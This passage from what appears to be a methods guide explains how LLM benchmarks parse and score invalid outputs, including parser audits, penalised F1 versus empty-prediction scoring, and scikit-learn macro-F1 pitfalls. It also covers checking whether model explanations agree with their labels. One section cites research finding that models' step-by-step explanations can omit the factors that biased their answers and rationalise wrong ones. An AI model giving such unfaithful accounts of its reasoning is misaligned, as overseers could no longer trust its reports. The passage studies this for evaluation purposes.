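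On multiple-choice tests, almost all of Qwen-3 32B's responses were readable, yet the model lost 23.8 points, 23.3 of them at the matching stage. This can happen when a parser extracts "B. Paris" and compares it with "B". Checking only the invalid-output rate would not have revealed the problem. On average, the model fell almost 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B rose six places with almost no change in its accuracy.

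Most of these are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and answers are easier to extract from newer commercial models. Wang and colleagues extracted an answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses by systems that included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But a poor parser can still misscore a strong model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, starting with a widely used scoring script that treats a full stop as a decimal point. The script reads "2.000" as 2, but in French it can mean two thousand. GPT-5 scored 80% in French. A parser that handled French number formats added 10 points, and correcting mistranslated questions added another 8.4. Gemma-3 27B scored 98% in English and 45% in Bengali, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals.

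### Whether format errors belong in the score

Researchers disagree about how to score a clear answer in the wrong format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regard formatting as a separate skill that should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* similarly argues that a dedicated instruction-following test should measure format, and that small differences such as bold type should not affect other scores. On this view, a drop in score caused by a missing answer box is weak evidence about whether the model can do the task.

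*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as wrong answers because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. There is also a practical reason to do this, since some software accepts only the exact label. If a program routes security alerts by label and the model returns a sentence, the program can't route the alert, however good the reasoning was. The developer could write a more tolerant parser, but it would need maintenance and would sometimes pick the wrong label.

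Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns how well the model classifies and the other how well it works with a particular piece of software. Measuring both takes two rates rather than a single score. The strict rate is the share of outputs in exactly the requested format, and the recoverable rate is the share from which a tolerant parser can extract an answer.

Mikhailov and colleagues report both. Averaged over the 12 judges, 76.9% of outputs had the requested format, and the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. These two figures have different denominators. Each output should contain five verdicts, so one badly written line makes the whole output fail the strict test but costs only one verdict. The researchers also ran the judges with one criterion per request, where each output contains one verdict and the rates are directly comparable. The averages were then 74.4%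 and 91.7%, so about 17 outputs in every 100 had a clear verdict in the wrong format. The rates for individual judges in that set-up differ widely:

| Judge | Strict format | Recoverable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0% | 94.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.1% | 69.3% |

In software that needs the exact format, Claude Sonnet 4 would fail on 27% of requests, but a tolerant parser could fix nearly all of those failures. A researcher comparing the quality of the verdicts can treat Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini as equally readable. Phi-4-mini has a more serious problem, since even the tolerant parser finds no verdict in almost a third of its outputs. An evaluator who publishes both rates should also compute the task score under each parser, with the same rule for the remaining failures. If the model is going into a product,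 the most important score comes from the parser the product will use.

### Auditing the parser

The recoverable rate depends on the parser's accuracy, so the evaluator has to check the parser against human readings. Published audits often check for only one kind of parser error. BenchHub manually checked 160 Korean responses that its improved patterns still rejected and found a valid answer in two, so false rejections were rare in that group. The audit did not test whether the patterns had correctly read the much larger number of responses they accepted.

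Wang and colleagues audited more responses, but with a similar gap. For each combination of model, test and access method, one of them took the lowest-scoring run and read every response that the pipeline had marked as wrong or unreadable. For one test with open-ended answers, the reviewer read a random sample of 100 instead. The reviewer disagreed with the pipeline on 17 of 1,280 responses, or 1.3%. Apart from that random sample, the audit left out the answers that the pipeline had marked as correct. If a model dismisses the right option and chooses another, but the parser picks the dismissed one, the response counts as correct and the reviewer never sees it.

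An audit that covers both kinds of mistake has five steps:

1. Finish the parser on practice responses and make no further changes before the audit.
2. Draw one random sample from the outputs that the parser accepted and another from those it rejected.
3. Ask a reader to apply the written validity rules and record the label in each response, or the lack of one. The reader should see neither the parser's result nor the correct label.
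4. Count a false rejection when the parser returned nothing and the reader found a valid answer. Count a false acceptance when the parser returned a label and the reader found a different answer or none.
5. Scale the counts up to the whole test and report both kinds of mistake.

Suppose a test has 10,000 outputs, of which the parser accepts 9,200 and rejects 800. The measured invalid-output rate is 8%. The reader checks 200 outputs from each group:

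| | Rejected by the parser | Accepted by the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the test | 800 | 9,200 |
| Outputs in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes in the sample | 60 had a valid answer | 1 had no answer, 3 had a different one |
| Estimated mistakes in the test | 240 | 46 and 138 |

The estimated number of truly invalid outputs is 800 − 240 + 46 = 606, which gives a rate of 6.1% instead of 8%. The 138 misread answers affect F1 but not this rate. The report should also state the denominator of each percentage. The 240 false rejections are 30% of the rejected outputs but only 2.6% of the valid ones, and a reader could easily mistake one figure for the other.

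Small samples leave the rate of false acceptances uncertain. Four mistakes in 200 is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5%, or roughly 70 to 460 outputs in this test. Even a sample of 300 with no mistakes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the models' scores are close, the evaluator needs a larger sample of accepted outputs, because a difference of one point could come from the parser.

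The evaluator should break the results down by model, language and the rule that produced each label. An average over all models would have hidden Gemma's trouble with Korean, and most of the false acceptances may come from one permissive pattern. Ten of the 17 disagreements in Wang and colleagues' audit came from a single test. If the audit leads to a parser change, the evaluator should run the new version on every model's stored responses, then audit it again on a fresh sample. This requires keeping the raw text, as Chen and Li did for all of their main responses, including the invalid ones.

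## How to score invalid outputs

Even a perfect parser finds no label in some responses, so the evaluator has to decide how those responses affect the score. The options are to exclude invalid outputs, count them as wrong, treat them as predictions of no category, give them the credit a random guess would earn, or multiply the score on valid outputs by one minus the invalid-output rate (IOR). The small STRIDE model with an F1 of 75% gave usable answers for two of six threats. Its score ranges from 18.75% to 75% depending on the option chosen.

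### Two accuracies for the same answers

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) publish accuracy both with and without invalid outputs. They gave eight language models 240 software vulnerability reports from outside researchers, who can earn rewards for finding flaws, and asked for a severity score from 0 to 10. Each score falls into one of five levels: none, low, medium, high or critical. They call an output invalid if it contains no score, refuses the task or discusses a different report.

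With a zero-shot prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 133 valid outputs and 107 invalid ones, and 46 of the valid outputs had the right level. Its valid-only accuracy is 46/133, or 34.59%. Its all-items accuracy, which counts invalid outputs as wrong, is 46/240, or 19.17%.

For accuracy, multiplying by (1 − IOR) gives the same result as counting invalid outputs as wrong. If a model gives *N* outputs, of which *V* are valid and *C* are correct, then 1 − IOR is *V*/*N*, and

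C/V × V/N = C/N

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, 34.59% × 133/240 = 19.17%.

The two results match only if the rate covers every output that the valid-only score leaves out. Of the model's 107 invalid outputs, 70 were refusals. An evaluator who counts refusals separately would find an invalid-output rate of 37/240, or 15.4%. Multiplying the valid-only score by (1 − 0.154) would then give 29.3%, which leaves out the refusals entirely. The rate used in the multiplier should therefore include refusals and abstentions, even if the evaluator also reports them separately.

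The valid-only score is useful to a developer who expects to fix the failures, because it estimates how well the model classifies when it answers. Using it this way assumes that the model would have done equally well on the items where it failed, which can't be tested from the valid answers. LLaMA-3.1-8B's valid-only score was 34.59%, but its accuracy on the full set could have been anywhere from 19%, if it had got all 107 failed reports wrong, to 64%, if it had got them all right.

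Leaving out failures also means scoring each model on a different set of reports. Mistral-7B gave only 115 valid outputs with the same prompt. The valid outputs from Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B could overlap on as few as eight reports, so the two valid-only scores may be weak evidence of which model is better. An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring both models on the reports for which both gave valid outputs, if there are enough of them.

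Simple baselines should also be scored on the same reports as the model. A program that always answered "medium" would be right on 94 of the 240 reports, or 39.2%. When Feng and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B to reason step by step, it scored 42.0% on the 176 reports where its output was valid and 30.8% on all 240. It seems to beat the baseline by about three points when only valid outputs count, but it loses by about eight when all reports count. The first comparison is unfair because the baseline's 39.2% covers all 240 reports, while the model's 42.0% covers only 176.

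Publishing both figures lets readers check explanations of why a score changed. Feng and colleagues found that small models improved greatly when the prompt included a worked example, and attribute this mostly to fewer invalid outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after they added the example.

| Model | All items, no example | All items, one example | Valid only, no example | Valid only, one example |
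|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.17 | 38.75 | 34.59 | 39.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.33 | 36.25 | 27.83 | 38.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.25 | 42.08 | 23.08 | 44.89 |

The explanation fits LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose by almost 20 points on all items but only five on valid outputs. It explains about half of Mistral-7B's gain. It does not fit Gemma-7B, which started with only 19 invalid outputs and nearly doubled its accuracy on the valid ones. The choice of measure also affects how the models rank without an example. Gemma-7B is the best of the three on all items but the worst on valid outputs.

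### The case for counting failures as wrong

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for the all-items score in *JMed48k*, which tests 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They count refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator and can't raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. They add that a licensing exam measures correct answers, which a refusal doesn't provide.

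This reasoning is sound for refusals and unreadable answers but weaker for server errors and timeouts, which the evaluator should retry.

Counting refusals as wrong can also distort a comparison between two conditions. Xun and colleagues measured how much models relied on images by removing the images from questions that had them. In a small share of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 models then gave no answer and explained that the figure was missing. This response is sensible but scores zero, while a guess would sometimes have been right. The rule therefore makes these models look somewhat more dependent on images than if they had guessed. Xun and colleagues checked this separately by forcing the models to guess, and left the main scores unchanged.

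### Chance credit

Counting invalid outputs as wrong favours models that guess over models that return no valid answer. On a test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average. An evaluator can remove this advantage by giving each invalid output a quarter of a point. The result is also the average score a product would get if it replaced every invalid output with a random choice.

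The effect is visible in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026), which tested six models on 2,492 four-option multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a Chinese tradition of interpreting a person's life from the time of birth. Li and Huang count invalid answers as wrong in their main results and give valid-only accuracy in an appendix. The chance-credit column below follows from their figures.

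| Model | Invalid | All items | With chance credit | Valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.6% (1st) | 76.8% (1st) | 79.5% (2nd) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.1% (2nd) | 75.1% (3rd) | 75.3% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.8% (3rd) | 76.3% (2nd) | 79.6% (1st) |

Each rule puts the three models in a different order. GLM-5.3 trails by more than four points in the valid-only column but is second in the all-items column. The all-items scores are so close, though, that none of the three models is clearly best. On the original set of 3,000 questions, Li and Huang found no statistically detectable difference among them.

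Neither column conclusively ranks the models by their knowledge of Bazi. The failures were concentrated on the harder questions, which require interpreting a particular birth chart. Kimi-K3 failed on 119 of the 1,038 chart questions but only 5 of the 1,454 questions about general rules. Leaving out its failures therefore makes the test easier, which accounts for about half a point of its four-point gain. The services that passed requests to the models may also have caused some failures, since Li and Huang reached four of the six models through a mixture of routes. For this reason, they warn against using the valid-only figures as a replacement ranking.

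The main objection to chance credit is that it gives the model credit for a guess it did not make, and the amount depends on how the evaluator assumes the model would guess. In the vulnerability study, replacing each failure with a random choice among the five levels would raise LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19.2% to about 28.1%. Always filling in "medium" would raise it to about 36.6%, assuming that medium reports are as common among the failures as in the whole test. This 36.6% is higher than the model's accuracy on its valid outputs, so most of the improvement would come from the replacement rule. Chance credit makes sense if a product will use such a rule, in which case the evaluator should test that exact rule.

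A related method adjusts every answer for guessing. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Alongside plain accuracy, he reports the average over all questions of

(correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and "chance" is the probability that a random guess would be right. With four options, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1/3, and random guessing averages 0. An invalid output with chance credit would also score 0, like a blank answer in an exam that deducts marks for mistakes. Epstein does not give this credit when a model declines to answer. A decline scores the same as a wrong answer.

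### When the ranking changes

Suppose model A has the higher valid-only accuracy, *a*, and model B has the lower one, *b*. Counting failures as wrong puts B ahead if

b/a > (1 − IOR of A) / (1 − IOR of B)

For Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, the left side is 75.26/79.60, or 0.945, and the right side is 0.9402/0.9976, or 0.942, so GLM-5.3 moves ahead. For models with about 80% accuracy, each extra percentage point of invalid outputs lowers the all-items score by about 0.8 points. A two-point lead can therefore disappear if the leader's rate of invalid outputs is about 2.5 percentage points higher.

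The rule for scoring invalid outputs hardly affects results when nearly all outputs are valid. Epstein leaves unreadable responses out of the scores and reports them separately. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points, to 73.7%. Neither would fall behind another model, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 would tie with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of Claude Sonnet 5.5's unreadable responses contained an answer followed by a correction, so a parser that accepted corrections could have scored them.

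The same policy did not work for Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned nothing for 67 of 284 requests. Epstein dropped the model from the comparison because its score would have been based on a biased selection of questions.

Excluding invalid outputs can also remove more data than the invalid-output rate suggests. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame each person in a story deserved. They exclude invalid answers when calculating accuracy. When measuring whether a model ranks the people in a story correctly, they exclude the whole story if any answer about it is invalid. If each story has three people and 5% of answers fail independently, this removes 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the stories. Yu and colleagues report valid-output rates alongside their results and caution that high agreement on valid answers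 does not show that a model reliably produces valid answers.

The table compares the rules in these studies with the one in the STRIDE study.

| Study | Invalid outputs in the main score | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Counted as wrong in one accuracy, left out of the other | Some counts of refusals and off-topic answers |
| Li and Huang | Counted as wrong | Invalid-output rates and valid-only accuracy |
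| Xun and colleagues | Counted as wrong, along with refusals and server errors | A separate check on refusals |
| Epstein | Left out if unreadable; declines never count as correct | Decline rates and the effect of counting unreadable answers as wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Left out | Valid-output rates |
| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Left out of F1, which they then multiply by (1 − IOR) | F1 before the penalty, and the IOR |

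### What penalised F1 assumes

Pourhanifeh and colleagues chose penalised F1, the valid-only F1 multiplied by (1 − IOR), because it reflects both label quality and output reliability. Readers can calculate it from two published numbers without knowing which items failed. Multiplying valid-only accuracy by (1 − IOR) is the same as counting every invalid output as wrong, but in most tasks the same multiplication applied to F1 doesn't match any simple rule for counting wrong answers.

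Let *P* be the number of labels that the model predicted in its valid outputs, and let *G* be the number of true labels on the same items. Predicted labels are either true positives or false positives, and true labels are either true positives or false negatives. F1 can therefore be written as 2TP / (P + G). If *r* is the invalid-output rate, then

penalised F1 = (1 − r) × 2TP / (P + G) = 2TP / [P/(1 − r) + G/(1 − r)]

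Dividing a count by (1 − r) scales it up from the valid outputs to the whole test. The formula behaves as if the invalid outputs contained predicted and true labels at the same average rates as the valid ones, but with no matches between them. With *V* valid outputs, each invalid output adds *P*/*V* false positives and *G*/*V* missed labels.

This assumes that the items on which the model fails have as many true labels as the others, and that a failure is as bad as making the model's usual number of predictions and getting them all wrong. A blank response contains no false positives, so the formula counts mistakes the model did not make.

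In a single-label task, it is reasonable to count an invalid output as one false positive and one missed label, because a wrong answer adds the same two errors. Each item has one true label and each valid output has one predicted label, so penalised micro F1 equals all-items accuracy.

Treating invalid outputs as empty predictions avoids the invented false positives. An empty prediction names no category, so it adds only missed labels, and the evaluator counts the actual true labels on the failed items. If *G* now covers every item in the test,

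empty-prediction F1 = 2TP / (P + G)

The 75% result from the STRIDE study shows how much scores can differ between the rules. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it with a few-shot prompt, had 3 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative on the two threats it answered. The full test has 14 true labels, so the four threats it failed to answer account for the other 10, along with 14 decisions where the correct answer is "no".

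| Rule for the four missing answers | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Toss a coin for each decision (average result) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 53.3% |
| Treat them as empty predictions | 3 | 1 | 11 | 33.3% |
| Multiply by (1 − IOR) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 25% |
| Count every missing decision as wrong | 3 | 15 | 11 | 18.75% |

The penalised score uses the counts its formula implies. The model predicted two labels per valid output, and the valid items had two true labels each, so the formula counts two false positives and two missed labels for each of the four invalid outputs. That makes 8 of each, but those four outputs actually had 10 missed labels and no false positives.

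Counting every missing decision as wrong is even harsher. It treats a blank response as if the model had rejected every correct category and chosen every incorrect one, which would require knowing all the answers. The resulting score is therefore useful only as a lower limit.

Llama-3.1-8B, with a few-shot prompt and no chat template, had no invalid outputs and scores 68.75% under every rule. It ranks second to the small model if the evaluator leaves out the failures, and beats it under every other rule in the table. The penalised score moves the small model from first place to 24th out of 26 set-ups. Penalised F1 works here because it removes a misleading result from the top of the table, but any rule that counted the missing answers would have done the same.

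Other rows show the formula's weaknesses. With a zero-shot prompt and its chat template, the general-purpose Llama-3.2-1B answered five threats, with "yes" for 29 of the 30 decisions. It failed on one other threat, which has a single true label. Because the model predicted so many labels elsewhere, the formula adds 5.8 false positives and 2.6 missed labels for that one failure, which lowers F1 from 61.9% to 51.6%. Treating the failure as an empty prediction would add only the one label the model actually missed, and F1 would be 60.5%.

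Llama-3.2-3B, with a few-shot prompt and the template, had no invalid outputs. The two models' penalised scores are almost identical, at 51.59% and 51.61%, but the empty-prediction rule puts the smaller model nine points ahead. The penalised scores don't show that one model marks nearly everything as a threat of every kind while the other is more selective. The empty-prediction rule doesn't solve this problem either, because F1 favours models that answer "yes" too often, and always answering "yes" would score 56% on this test.

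In a single-label task, an invalid output scored as an empty prediction counts only as a missed label, while a wrong answer counts as both a missed label and a false positive. Under this scoring, LLaMA-3.1-8B's micro F1 in the vulnerability study would be 2 × 46 / (133 + 240), or 24.7%, compared with an all-items accuracy of 19.2%. A model could therefore raise its score by returning nothing when it was unsure. That might be desirable, but the evaluator should choose it deliberately.

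The rule is also unsuitable for accuracy in yes-or-no tasks, because an empty prediction counts as "no" and is often right. On the STRIDE test, a model that never produced a usable answer would score 61% accuracy under this rule.

### Failures that fall on one class

Penalised F1 is least reliable when failures are concentrated in one class. Suppose a company uses a model to find the 20 threats among 100 messages. The model gives invalid outputs for 10 of the threats and for none of the harmless messages. On the other 90 messages, it finds 9 threats, misses 1 and raises 4 false alarms.

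Suppose a second model also fails on 10 messages, all of them harmless. It finds 18 of the 20 threats, misses 2 and raises 4 false alarms.

| Measure | Fails on 10 threats | Fails on 10 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid-output rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recall on valid outputs | 90% | 90% |
| Valid-only F1 | 78.3% | 85.7% |
| Penalised F1 | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Empty-prediction F1 | 54.5% | 85.7% |
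| Recall on all 20 threats | 45% | 90% |
| All-items accuracy | 85% | 84% |

The first model misses more than half of the threats, but its penalised F1 is only about seven points below the second model's. The formula treats the first model's ten failures as if they were spread evenly across the messages. Since only one in nine of the valid messages is a threat, it counts those failures as about 1.1 missed threats instead of 10. It also adds about 1.4 false alarms that never happened.

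All-items accuracy is no better. It ranks the first model slightly higher, and it gives equal weight to every failure, whether or not the message was a threat. Empty-prediction F1 and recall on all items reveal the problem because both count the threats that the model never classified.

The empty-prediction rule can hide invalid outputs. The second model's F1 is the same as if it had answered all 100 messages, because the rule counts a missing answer on a harmless message as correctly ignoring it. That score is accurate if the software delivers messages with no valid answer as normal, but if a person has to read them, it leaves out the work of checking ten extra messages.

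Safety filters can make failures depend on the class in real tasks. A model may also refuse to discuss serious vulnerabilities but assess minor ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B's 70 refusals in the vulnerability study could follow this pattern, but the overall count doesn't show whether they do.

### When software adds "INVALID" as a class

Evaluators often record "INVALID" as the prediction when the parser finds no label. This can lower macro F1 for no good reason. According to scikit-learn's documentation, its F1 function by default includes every label that appears in either the reference answers or the predictions, so "INVALID" becomes an additional category. Because it never appears in the reference answers, it has no true positives, and the macro average includes its F1 of zero.

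Suppose a classifier with six categories has a macro F1 of 84%. If one output among 10,000 is invalid, the function includes a seventh score of zero in the average, and the result falls to 84% × 6/7, or 72%. With two categories, one invalid output would lower a macro F1 of 90% to 60%. This penalty is far too large for one failure, and further failures would not increase it, because the extra category's score is already zero.

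The function's default setting for yes-or-no tasks gives some protection, because a third value stops the program with an error. But an evaluator who follows the advice in the error message to choose another type of average, and picks "macro", gets the extra zero.

Passing the list of permitted categories through the function's `labels` setting solves this problem. The function then ignores "INVALID" as a category but still counts each invalid output as a missed label for its true category, which is the empty-prediction rule. In multi-label tasks, evaluators usually store predictions as a grid of zeros and ones, and a row of zeros for an invalid output has the same effect without a special setting.

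In a single-label task, the extra "INVALID" category does not distort micro F1. Each invalid output counts as a false positive for "INVALID" and a false negative for the true category, so micro F1 equals accuracy over all items. Passing the list of permitted categories also changes micro F1, giving the higher score that LLaMA-3.1-8B would get if its invalid outputs were treated as empty predictions.

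Deleting the invalid rows before calling the function can cause the opposite error. Only one of the 240 vulnerability reports has the level "none". If a model's output for that report is invalid and the model never predicts "none" for any other report, the level disappears from both lists. The function then averages four levels instead of five, leaving out a score of zero. If the other four average 45%, the macro F1 rises from 36% to 45%. Listing the permitted categories also prevents this error, because the function then scores the missing level as zero by default.

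### What to report

Evaluators have published failure rates alongside ordinary scores for several years. *Adaptable and Reliable Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an "uncertainty/error rate", which is the number of refusals, other uncertain outputs, and unrelated or hallucinated outputs, divided by the number of test items. The paper reports this rate beside accuracy and F1 and does not multiply it into either.

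Wang and colleagues do not explain how failures affect accuracy and F1, and their published numbers suggest that the two scores count failures differently. When they gave Qwen-7B a few examples and asked it to sort shop products into four categories, it had an accuracy of 67.4%, an F1 of 82.3% and a failure rate of 18.1%. Dividing the accuracy by the share of successful outputs gives 67.4 / 0.819, or 82.3%, which matches the F1. The accuracy seems to count failures as wrong, and the F1 seems to leave them out. A reader comparing the two scores might conclude that the model was unusually good on some categories, when the gap probably comes from the missing answers.

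An evaluator can avoid this confusion by publishing three results for each model:

- The valid-only score, with the number of valid outputs and a warning that other models may have answered different items.
- The all-items score, with its rule. For accuracy, failures count as wrong. For F1, the most transparent choice is to treat them as empty predictions, which counts the labels that the model really missed and adds no false positives.
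- The invalid-output rate for each class, which is the share of items with that true label for which the model gave no valid answer.

Penalised F1 can appear as an additional figure, especially for comparison with earlier work, but it should not replace these results.

For a single-label task, the simplest way to provide all three is to add a column for missing answers to the confusion matrix. The first threat detector's results would look like this:

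| True class | Predicted threat | Predicted harmless | No valid answer | Invalid-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 0 | 0% |

Readers can calculate every score in this comparison from these six counts. The problem is easy to see in the last column but not in the overall rate of 10%. Refusals and abstentions each need their own column. How much a refusal, a missed threat or a false alarm matters depends on how the model will be used.

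In a multi-label task, an item with three labels counts towards the invalid-output rates of all three categories. In the STRIDE example, the two threats that Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it answered have true labels only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Every threat with a true label of spoofing, repudiation or elevation of privilege received an invalid output, so the rate for each of those categories is 100%. The F1 of 75% therefore does not test whether the model can recognise those three of the six categories.

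Rates for small classes need their counts beside them. A rate of 100% means little for a class with one item, and most STRIDE categories have only slightly more. A rate of 0% on five items does not show that failures are rare. When the classes are large enough, their rates also help explain a change in ranking. If one model leads on valid outputs and another on all items, the rates show which kinds of items the first model would have to answer to keep its lead.

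## How to check that an explanation supports its label

All the scores so far depend only on the labels. When a model also explains its label, people may use the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, so an evaluator should test it too. Three properties need separate checks:

- An explanation agrees with the label if it supports the category the model chose.
- It is correct if its claims about the item are true and its reasoning holds.
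- It is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to the answer.

Suppose a classifier must label an attack in which someone secretly reads traffic on a network link. If it answers "Tampering. The attacker reads the traffic but changes nothing", the explanation is correct but disagrees with the label. If it answers "Tampering. The attacker alters the traffic", the explanation agrees with the label but is false. If it answers "Information disclosure. The attacker reads the traffic", the explanation is correct and agrees with the label, but the text doesn't show whether it is faithful, because the model might have copied the label from a similar example in the prompt and then written a plausible reason for it.

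An explanation that contradicts its label is not necessarily unfaithful, and an unfaithful explanation may not contradict its label. Pourhanifeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the contradictions in the STRIDE study as unfaithful explanations, in the sense used by Turpin and colleagues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Patil's summary in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), Turpin and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations can leave out factors that biased the answer and can rationalise wrong answers. An explanation that rationalises an answer agrees with it, so a check for contradictions would miss it. A low contradiction rate is therefore no evidence that a model's explanations are faithful. A contradiction does not prove unfaithfulness either, because a model can reason to one label and then write another by mistake.

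### Inferring the label from the explanation

Agreement is the easiest of the three properties to test:

1. Remove the label from the response and keep the explanation.
2. Give the explanation to a person or a second model, along with the definitions of the permitted labels but not the original item.
3. Ask which label the explanation supports, with "unclear" as a permitted answer.
4. Compare the result with the model's label, and record agreement, a contradiction or an unclear explanation.

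Hiding the label keeps the reader from taking a vague explanation as support for it, and hiding the item keeps them from classifying it themselves. Without the "unclear" option, the reader would have to guess which label a vague explanation was meant to support, and with six categories most guesses would be wrong and would look like contradictions.

In a multi-label task, the reader should decide for each category whether the explanation supports it, rejects it or does not mention it. The response is contradictory if the explanation rejects a category the model chose or supports one it left out. If the explanation does not mention a chosen category, that label is unexplained, which is a milder fault.

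The reader must also distinguish a view that the explanation endorses from one that it only mentions. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, tested this kind of case with scenarios about the word "previous". In one, a patient's dose has risen from 15 mg to 20 mg, and an assistant proposes 25 mg. The plan must name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, but the patient's record lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose". A reviewer criticises the assistant's plan, and the model under test must judge whether the reviewer is right.

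In one set of trials, the reviewer was right and explained why, but the models still gave 178 wrong verdicts. Ekekezie used another language model to analyse the explanations for those verdicts. All 178 explanations stated the correct reading of "previous", but 176 then set it aside in favour of the wording in the record. A checker that only looked for the correct reading would report 178 contradictions, although nearly all the explanations supported the wrong verdict.

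### Recomputing a label that follows by rule

Sometimes the label follows from the explanation by a fixed rule, and a program can check it exactly. The severity scores in the vulnerability study come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor rates a flaw on eight measures, such as how much access an attacker needs and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality. These ratings form a "vector", which a published formula converts to a score from 0 to 10. When Feng and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, they asked for both the vector and the score, so they could recompute the score from the model's own vector.

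One vector had the most severe rating in all eight places, so its correct score was 10.0, but DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B both scored it 9.8. DeepSeek-R1's explanation relied on a value attributed to an "official calculator", and LLaMA-3.1-405B's used a made-up numerical weight for scope, one of the ratings.

The formula shows where 9.8 may have come from. Scope records whether an attack can affect resources outside the vulnerable component's authority. If it cannot, the other seven ratings give 3.89 points for ease of attack and 5.87 for impact. The total is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8. If it can, the impact part rises to 6.05, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

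(3.89 + 6.05) × 1.08 = 10.7, which the formula caps at 10.0.

The vector has a changed scope, but 9.8 is the correct score for an unchanged one.

A program that recomputes the score from the vector removes this kind of error. It needs no judge model, so the result is exact as long as the program reads the vector correctly. In this case the severity level would not change, because 9.8 and 10.0 both count as critical, but the order of a list sorted by score could change. Recomputation cannot find errors in the vector itself.

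### Contradictions in code review

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often models contradict themselves when they review short Python programs. The test has more than 700 tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. The first of three prompts asked only for "yes" or "no", the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected program as well.

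For the two prompts with explanations, GPT-4o labelled each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear. The table shows the contradictions for four of the models.

| Model | Contradictions | Rejected code that the explanation favoured | Accepted code that the explanation faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
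| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude-4.5-sonnet, had a more even split. Each model was given more than 1,400 programs with two prompts, so the contradictions were about 2% of GPT-4o's responses and 5% of Gemini's. Going by the published totals, the checker found 2 of GPT-4o's explanations unclear and 166 of Gemini's. Without an "unclear" option, it would have had to put those 166 in another category.

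The consequences of a contradiction depend on its direction. If a model rejects code although its explanation supports accepting it, a developer may waste time looking for a fault. If it accepts code while describing a defect, software that reads only the verdict will let the defect through.

GPT-4o's contradictions tended to be rejections, which is not very surprising because most of its verdicts were rejections. On the largest of the three sets of tasks, with the prompt that added only an explanation, it rejected all the faulty programs and 74% of the correct ones, or about 87% overall. If contradictions occurred equally often in both kinds of verdict, about 87% of them would be rejections. It is more surprising that 88% of Gemini's contradictions were acceptances, because Gemini rejected about 62% of programs under the same conditions.

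The checker had access to the verdict, which may have influenced how it assessed the explanation. It also judged GPT-4o's own responses, and Jin and Chen report no comparison with human readers. These counts are therefore useful for finding responses to inspect but are weak evidence of the true rates.

Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs when it answered only "yes" or "no", and 59% when it also had to explain its answer. An evaluator studying explanations should treat the prompt that requests them as a separate set-up with its own scores. Pourhanifeh and colleagues recommend asking only for labels unless the evaluation also covers the explanations.

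### How an imperfect checker distorts the rate

PRIMEAPE, the test of language models as judges, shows how much the measured rate depends on the checker. For each of its 2,205 pairs of texts, in seven languages, a human annotator had the same choices as the judges (A, B or a tie) and wrote a reason for each decision. In two of the test conditions, the judges also wrote a reason before each verdict.

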